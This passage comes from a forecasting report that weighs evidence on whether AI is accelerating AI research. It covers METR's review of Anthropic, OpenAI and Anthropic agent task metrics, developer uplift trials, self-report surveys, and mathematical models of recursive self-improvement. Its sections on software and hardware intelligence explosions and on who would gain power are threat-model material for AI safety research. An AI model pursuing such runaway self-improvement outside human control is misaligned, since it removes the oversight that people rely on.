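OpenAI reported a much smaller change on a similar index. According to a Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI. That is about 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the period since late 2024, compared with METR's figure of 90% for Anthropic.

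Part of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. METR divided Anthropic's recent pace by its earlier pace. The OpenAI comparison divides OpenAI's recent pace by Epoch's estimate for leading models in general, which covers an overlapping period. Any pick-up since August 2025 therefore raises both numbers and makes the ratio between them smaller. An average over more than a year would also hide an acceleration that began only in the last few months.

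The difference between the companies' records may still be real. A company that is catching up will speed up relative to its own past, even if the best models in the field improve no faster than before. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record was catching up. If so, METR's finding is weaker evidence of how fast the best available AI is improving. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing its own pace before August 2025, measured on the same index and including its unreleased models.

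### What caused the acceleration

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into training models. Companies already use more of it for each generation, so it could explain faster progress only if its growth had sped up. This counts against one explanation Todd offered in May, that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount for Claude Mythos Preview, which cost users about five times as much and was perhaps five times as large. Such an increase would have brought future progress forward without making the faster pace sustainable.

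METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is much less secure. On the simplest interpretation, a company progressing at twice its old rate would still be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on what caused the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

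According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's exclusion of training compute addresses only part of this argument, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and computing power for experiments. Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to research compute in particular.

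These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they divide the credit differently. Suppose that AI agents let each researcher prepare three times as many experiments, and the company buys the computing power to run them. An economist who adds up inputs will correctly record an increase in spending. Someone who compares this with what would have happened without AI will also be correct to credit AI with most of the gain, since the researchers could not have used the extra computing power without it.

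METR's 80% still conflicts with Tadepalli's estimate of less than half. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic would be progressing more than 1.5 times as fast as before even without AI's help, and its future pace would depend heavily on whether it can keep buying inputs at the current rate. If METR is right, better models should speed up progress further even if spending levels off. Outsiders cannot properly judge which is right because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence METR used to weigh the possible causes.

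Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow further progress. In the published part, METR reported no evidence of significant limits from algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the limits had changed several times during the study as more detailed information arrived.

### Staff estimates and counts of code

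The twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported came largely from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. The average was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier for another model, Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because an individual's productivity is different from the speed of the whole company.

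METR (2026) had already questioned answers from a staff survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also cited its own earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions of this kind.

OpenAI used a more careful question, asking 101 people in its research division what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Greenblatt's formula for labour and research compute can convert these answers into implied speed-ups. A team willing to work with 60% of its staff to keep the agents values them as much as a 1.67-fold increase in labour, which would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. The answer about computing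 power implies progress about 1.2 times as fast.

Those figures fit OpenAI's 17% increase on its capability index far better than a twelvefold gain. The match proves little, since the question was hypothetical and respondents may have thought about finishing their current projects rather than about progress in general. Still, enthusiasm has less effect on people's answers when they must weigh AI against something they already value than when they imagine their work without it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found 27 of 28 researchers would rather have its newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That shows a strong preference but doesn't set an upper or lower bound on the company's speed.

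Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity and not quality. Claude's high share of the company's code is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show that people are writing less. If AI wrote exactly 80% of an eightfold total, people would still be writing 1.6 times as much code as before.

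Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate research output from the eightfold figure. Assuming that each line of code was as valuable as before, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone at least doubled a researcher's output. The METR note says that this is Kwa's opinion and that colleagues disagree. On Greenblatt's formula, a true doubling of labour would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, which is within METR's range for Anthropic. The assumption about value is the weak point, since the note acknowledges that much of the extra code may be worth little.

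Anthropic has also published tests of its models' research skills, including a recurring one in which a model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*. On the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures, which Anthropic published days after it filed to sell shares to the public. Even if they are accurate, speeding up one program 52-fold does not make a whole training run 52 times faster.

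### How much of the work agents finish

OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that their own researchers gave to AI agents. Anthropic instead estimates what share of all its AI research Claude "leads". The table shows how the measures differ.

| Company and measure | What counts | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, task success | An agent completes a delegated task without human intervention | October 2026: 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours |
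| Google, task success | An agent completes a task of a given length | 80% success at about nine minutes, by Naam's reading |
| Anthropic, R&D Automation Index | Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision | August 2026: 26% of AI research and development, weighted by human working time |

OpenAI's 46% success rate and Anthropic's 26% share measure different things. OpenAI's measure covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic's index is meant to cover all of the company's research, but it includes work that AI leads under human supervision. An agent could finish half of its tasks while leading very little of a company's work, if researchers gave it only small, well-defined jobs. It could also lead a quarter of the work while regularly needing someone to step in.

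OpenAI's averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of launches of training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a separate breakdown by broad category for August to October, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The low figure for infrastructure matters because other researchers depend on that infrastructure, so mistakes in it can delay many projects at once.

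OpenAI warned that its rising success rates may partly reflect changes in what people delegate. Researchers may give agents harder work as they improve, which would make the rates understate the improvement, but they may also learn which jobs agents do well, which would make the rates overstate it. In the company's earlier figures, from September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Rundown AI notes that the charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the published rates were too high if those tasks failed more often than the rest.

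OpenAI's September announcement that it had built an "automated research intern" should be read with these limits in mind. The company used the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't require the system to work alone or succeed most of the time. In the same publication, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not be as fast as the growth in its measures of agent use.

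Agent use has grown faster than success. By October, the average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At list prices, the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but available computing power had also grown so much that OpenAI could not tell how much of the rise came from agents.

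Anthropic's index rose even more steeply, from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that Anthropic grades how much of each task Claude does by itself and weights the tasks by the human working time they represent. "Leading" is a high grade, but short of full autonomy. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Claude also supplied some of the ratings, so the index could rise without any change in the work if newer versions of the model rate the same work more generously than older ones did.

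Two values are too few to determine the index's future path. A straight line through the February and August values reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same values, which is often how a technology spreads, would already be above 90% in February 2027. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, and thought nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These projections all assume that the remaining tasks resemble those Claude has already taken over. OpenAI's figures of 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code suggest that the remaining tasks may be different.

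### Who supplies the ideas

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe AI mainly as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research primarily by helping people rather than by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. OpenAI interviewed researchers about the main ideas behind two recent models. Such evidence is rare, and it covers a part of research that success rates do not measure.

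Researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Models had only helped to implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea himself, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

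This is a small sample, and people may misremember where an idea came from or have reasons to claim it. But the change between two models only months apart is an early sign that matters for the step from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which depends on research taste. OpenAI's researchers still complained that agents show poor judgment and produce "AI slop", meaning careless output that someone must check closely. One researcher thought that people currently had better ideas, but had "no confidence" that this would last.

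### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam uses the companies' task data to test whether benchmark time horizons describe real research. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google published data for only one period, when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model, so its figures give no growth rate. Naam raises the reported figure for OpenAI to allow for researchers who set ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

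He then used the ECI scores of each company's models to estimate what their 80% horizon should be. The estimate was about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the measured figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the measured figure. He adds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold.

Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task. If that accounts for the full tenfold difference that Naam cites, the gap shrinks to a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. With a doubling time of four months, benchmark horizons would then run seven or eight months ahead of real research instead of about 20, a delay that would matter for a forecast without overturning it.

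The rest probably reflects the kind of work as well as its length. Researchers' requests are often vague, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. On the simple curve from the previous section, if 15% of tasks of any length are impossible for the agent, the 50% horizon falls by only 30%, but the 80% horizon falls by three-quarters. If 20% are impossible, the agent cannot reach 80% success at any task length. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect. He finds that uncertainty in the adjustment does not change his conclusions much, but the 80% figure depends on the adjustment more than a 50% figure would.

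The more serious conflict is over how fast the horizon is growing. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts, so the gap is widening. As a rough check, the table below is based on a logistic curve drawn through OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, with the two groups of tasks treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
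|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% values are fragile because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, so the close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. Still, the pattern suggests that Naam's and METR's findings may both be right, with agents completing much longer tasks than before but still failing at many short ones.

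METR has found that 50% and 80% time horizons grow at very similar rates on its benchmark tasks. A real difference between their growth rates at OpenAI would therefore conflict with METR's finding, and definitions could not explain the conflict.

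## Trials and field studies of how much AI speeds up work

AI companies' published figures on their research describe what happened while staff were using AI. A forecast of a rapid transition also needs an estimate of what would have happened without AI, because AI speeds up its own development only by as much as it adds to the research. Comparing heavy users with light users does not give that estimate, because productive people may take up new tools sooner and people tend to use AI on tasks where they expect it to help.

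Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin flip decides whether a developer may use AI on a task, the tasks with and without AI will on average be equally hard and alike in other ways, including ones nobody thought to measure. Any difference in completion time beyond what chance would produce is then the effect of allowing AI. Self-reports are weaker evidence because people have to estimate how long the work would have taken in circumstances they never experienced.

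### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

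Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so they worked 0.84 times as fast as without it. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of almost 40%.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. Much stronger models have replaced those tools, and the setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and set high standards, and the developers already knew them. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply elsewhere or to later models. A single trial also settles little. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, shows that repeat trials could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more if the effect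 varies between settings as much as it does in medical and economic trials.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. For the returning developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR considers both figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also reduced pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

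Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts five of them to 15 minutes but doesn't help with the others. AI saves 37.5% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, even a perfectly run trial on the remaining seven will measure a saving of only 21%.

Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to lean high, compared with 6% overall in METR's data. But a reanalysis can't recover data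 on tasks that developers never submitted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models do speed developers up materially, but METR considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

### How far to trust self-reports

As trials become harder to run, forecasters have to rely more on what people say about their own productivity. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of the work, using three versions of the question, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

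If AI changes which tasks people choose to do, they can report a large gain in speed and a smaller gain in value. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) separates uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in value. For example, a researcher might use AI to make a chart in an hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. If they would have skipped the chart without AI, then AI hasn't saved them 19 hours. METR suspects that people who answer questions about uplift think about the tasks they do now, which may also be true of the polls of Anthropic's staff.

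The answers about value may be too high as well. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

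In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, but this may not be the right correction for other self-reports. METR knows of no other study that has compared beliefs with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. The error may be smaller now that people have more experience with AI, or larger now that agents do more of the work out of sight. Self-reports are therefore better evidence that uplift is growing than of its size. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for a year later, though this comparison relies on memory.

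### From more code to finished work

Records of actual output don't rely on people's memory and can cover whole companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the shared code. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

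That rise also reflects other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they adopted AI with how output changed over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

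Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Someone who writes more code for other reasons will also accumulate more AI-written code, so some of the apparent effect may be higher output raising AI use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. But the company placed no limits on AI use, and they think its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

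The gain also depended on the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could have been chance. This fits METR's 2025 result for mature projects and suggests that results differ between studies partly because people were working on different code.

The extra code about doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer, because the company's total tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, that measure would miss many defects and any slow decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

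Gains in coding also lead to smaller gains in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. A release may now contain more than it used to, so 30% could understate the benefit. But someone also has to decide what goes into a release, test it and make the parts work together. If these steps have not sped up as much as coding, they will limit the overall gain, much as the hours not spent coding do in a research project.

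In research, someone must also judge whether the result is sound and worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents do all the engineering on unpublished research questions, then asked the original authors to assess the two results. The authors rejected both. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, since a system that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. But they do show that an agent can complete the engineering without producing research that experts accept, and measuring only the amount of code or the number of completed experiments would miss that failure.

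### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI were greatly speeding up research, public records of discoveries should eventually show it, regardless of who made the discoveries or how they used AI. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026 in computer security, mathematics and algorithm optimisation. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that mistakes probably remained despite its checks.

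| Field | What changed by August 2026 | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Security | OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities by early August, against 6 in all of 2025; Microsoft's annual rate was about 2.5 times that of 2025 | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | Monthly combinatorics preprints rose from 377 in January to 743 in July; AI helped solve three problems on well-known lists | Some acceleration, hard to measure |
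| Algorithms | None of seven long-running series, including chess software and the training of small AI models, showed a clear change of slope | No clear acceleration |

The number of discoveries can grow faster than the number of important ones. METR found that the more serious categories of vulnerability had generally grown less. It also cites the security company VulnCheck, which recorded 45% more disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. The second figure may still rise, because exploitation can come months or years after disclosure. The count of mathematics preprints has a similar weakness, because it doesn't measure how much of the work is new or correct.

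The flat result for algorithms matters most for a rapid transition, since more efficient algorithms are one of the main products of AI research. METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported that AI could improve on the best known solutions to algorithmic problems at trivial cost. One possible explanation is that people have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Another is that AI companies keep their algorithmic discoveries secret, in which case the public record would stay flat even if progress inside the companies had sped up considerably. The study is therefore evidence against a broad acceleration in public algorithms, but provides little evidence about progress inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

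### What carries over to AI research

None of these studies measured researchers at a leading AI company using its best internal models. The results could understate the speedup for those researchers, who have newer tools, more practice and almost unlimited use of them. They could also overstate it, because much of AI research is waiting for experiments and interpreting them. If AI multiplied research labour by 1.46, the factor He and colleagues estimated for pull requests, Greenblatt's formula would imply progress about 1.2 times as fast with research compute held fixed. That is close to the speedup implied by what OpenAI's researchers said they would give up to keep their agents, though pull requests are a poor measure of research labour.

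Some studies use tasks closer to AI research. METR (2026) recommends public competitions such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, because researchers can compare agents' contributions with human progress over time. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs about $2,500 of human labour. It then gave agents budgets totalling more than $10,000 to find improvements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found none that held up on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real ones, but people became better value at some budget no higher than $3,000, enough to buy an improvement of about 1.2% from human labour. The agents worked alone, so the study did not measure how much they could help a skilled person, and newer models may do better.

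In a November 2026 pilot, METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning adjusts a model that has already had its main training.) Everyone had AI, so the design avoids the reluctance to work without it that spoiled the developer trial. Researchers could repeat the pilot for each new model and multiply the gains together, though the errors would multiply too.

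Researchers can also calculate total uplift by timing a fixed task done with AI and estimating how long it would take without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing engineers with the latest AI on about 50 tasks, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per new model, or perhaps ten times as much for specialist work such as AI research. That is cheap given the importance of the decisions it could inform. However, the result would depend on the estimates of time without AI, which become harder to check as fewer people work without it.

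In all of these tasks, someone else has chosen the goal and the result is quick to check. A researcher at an AI company also has to decide which problem deserves months of work and scarce computing power, and a bad choice may not show until long after an eight-hour trial has ended. A large measured uplift on these tasks would therefore be good evidence of progress towards an automated coder, but much weaker evidence of progress towards a superhuman AI researcher.

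## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up AI research

Researchers use mathematical models to estimate what happens when AI helps build better AI systems, which then help with the next round of research. Trials and company records cannot show the effect of this feedback because they measure how much AI helps researchers at one moment.

Most of these models build on the economics of innovation, in which researchers improve a technology by finding ideas, and each new idea is harder to find than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing steadily. AI could break this pattern, because a better AI model also adds to the research workforce.

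### Returns to research

Software efficiency is the capability that a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If a new training method matches an old model with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Returns to research, or *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In symbols, efficiency *S* grows with cumulative effort *E* as

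*S* = *E*^*r*

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the company puts in twice as much effort each month. But the next doubling also needs more effort. For *S* to double, *E* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. With twice the workforce, it therefore takes

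2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Effort needed, relative to the previous doubling | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 12, 16, 22, 29 |

When *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. At *r* = 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 58 months. No real technology can improve without limit, so before then *r* must fall or something else must hold progress back.

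A rapid transition is still possible if *r* is below 1. Progress slows after AI takes over the research, but the takeover itself could give a large initial boost. If efficiency had been doubling every 12 months and the first doubling after full automation took one month, then at *r* = 0.7 the first six doublings would take a little over 14 months, compared with six years at the old pace.

### Evidence for the value of r

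The usual way to estimate *r* is to divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, *r* was 1.5. Eth and Davidson (2025) did this for several areas of computing in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the computing power needed to run a system with a given level of performance fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers in each field, and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, so *r* was probably above 1.

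The estimates vary widely. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, cites Epoch AI estimates ranging from 0.8 to 3.5 across several fields. It also cites Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6), which allows for kinds of progress other than efficiency. At 1.2, a 12-month doubling would be followed by doublings of 10.7, 9.5 and 8.5 months. At 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would produce accelerating progress.

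More recent data have not narrowed the range for *r* much. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast algorithms for leading models improve. The estimates run from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research effort tripled each year, roughly as fast as staff and chips have grown, *r* would be between 0.8 and 2.1.

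All of these figures describe research by people. Automated researchers might find ideas differently, and returns could fall as software approaches its limits. A count of researchers also leaves out the computing power they used, which grew quickly over the same years.

### Experiments need computing power

The derivation above assumes that research needs only researchers. AI research also needs experiments, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many researchers can run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of models.

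Greenblatt's formula for labour and research compute shows how much this could matter. With compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by a factor of 1.46 instead of 2. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling of efficiency still needs 1.59 times as much effort as the last, so it takes about 8% longer. The sequence that began 12, 9.5, 7.6 and 6.0 months becomes 12, 13, 14 and 15. Progress would accelerate only if *r* were above about 1.8. (This correction applies to an *r* that measures labour and compute together. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 is the return to cognitive work alone, so applying it there would count the limit twice.)

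Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments need. If each doubling of efficiency halves that requirement, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold goes back to 1. This depends on whether small experiments remain informative. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that algorithms improved by about 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. If many improvements help only large models, researchers will have to keep running large experiments to find them, and efficiency gains will relieve the shortage of computing power much less. One attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

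Training a new leading model also takes time, about three months by Forethought's estimate, though fine-tuning an existing one is much quicker. A discovery that only a fully retrained model can use does not enlarge the AI workforce until that training ends. Eth and Davidson expect training runs to become shorter as algorithms improve, so they treat training time as a delay rather than a barrier.

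### Better chips and more factories

If software improvements run out, AI could still speed up its own development by improving hardware. Forethought divides this feedback into three loops. It calls its estimates of the odds and limits very rough, and they assume that regulation, conflict and other human obstacles do not interfere.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
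|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research and engineering | Months to train a model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Chip research and design | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

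The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns seem higher. Each doubling of research on hardware has historically led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots could build new robots twice as fast, so any improvement in the robots themselves would make the loop accelerate. Forethought estimates a 90% chance that progress would eventually accelerate with all three loops running.

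The transition could therefore stall and later resume. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about a thousandfold gain, and a slower explosion driven by hardware follows later. A forecaster who saw the software explosion fade could wrongly conclude that the danger had passed. The type of explosion also affects who holds power. A software explosion alone would concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms, probably in the United States, while a hardware explosion would give more power to countries with strong industry.

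### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

The derivations so far have assumed that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the present mixture of people and AI could sustain an acceleration. Their calibration depends on the returns to research, how much research effort rises when AI capabilities rise, and how much capabilities rise when algorithms become more efficient. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If their product is greater than 1, progress will keep accelerating even with a fixed number of people and chips. In the simple derivation, doubling efficiency doubled research effort, so the last two elasticities multiplied to 1 and the condition became *r* > 1.

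They calculate that for the feedback to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reported uplift suggests that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, AI would need to multiply research productivity about sevenfold every year, but it appears to have multiplied it a little over threefold. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but appears to be strengthening.

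The 9% is probably less reliable than the comparison makes it look. People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But the 9% is also an average over a period when the effect was growing, so the latest points may have added more.

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the feedback would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only about 1.7.

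Both estimates predate METR's report that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If METR is right, AI is already having a large effect on the speed of progress, but that does not show that the threshold has been passed, because the threshold depends on how much each further gain in capability adds to research.

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that is equivalent to about 2.6 times as much research labour. If this increase built up while Anthropic's models gained 20 points on the index, each point added roughly 5% to research labour. If it built up over only ten points, each added roughly 10%. For each point to add 15%, nearly all of the increase would need to have come within about seven points. This is possible, since METR saw signs that AI's contribution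 grew late in the period, but the twofold figure alone is not enough to establish it.

METR's finding would not close the gap in Naam's estimate either. Even if the feedback were twice as strong as he assumed, it would still need to become 2.5 to 5 times stronger. Naam also attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with competitors, and if he is right, his estimate would change less. However, Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted so long.

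Feedback that passes the threshold could also fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%, but no improvement to that step could cut the total by more than half. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, but some of that work has limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

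In another loop, more capable models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to build still more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues left this loop out of their main calibration because it works more slowly, but with it included, a weaker research loop would be enough. The revenue loop is already operating within AI companies, whatever its effect on the wider economy.

### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

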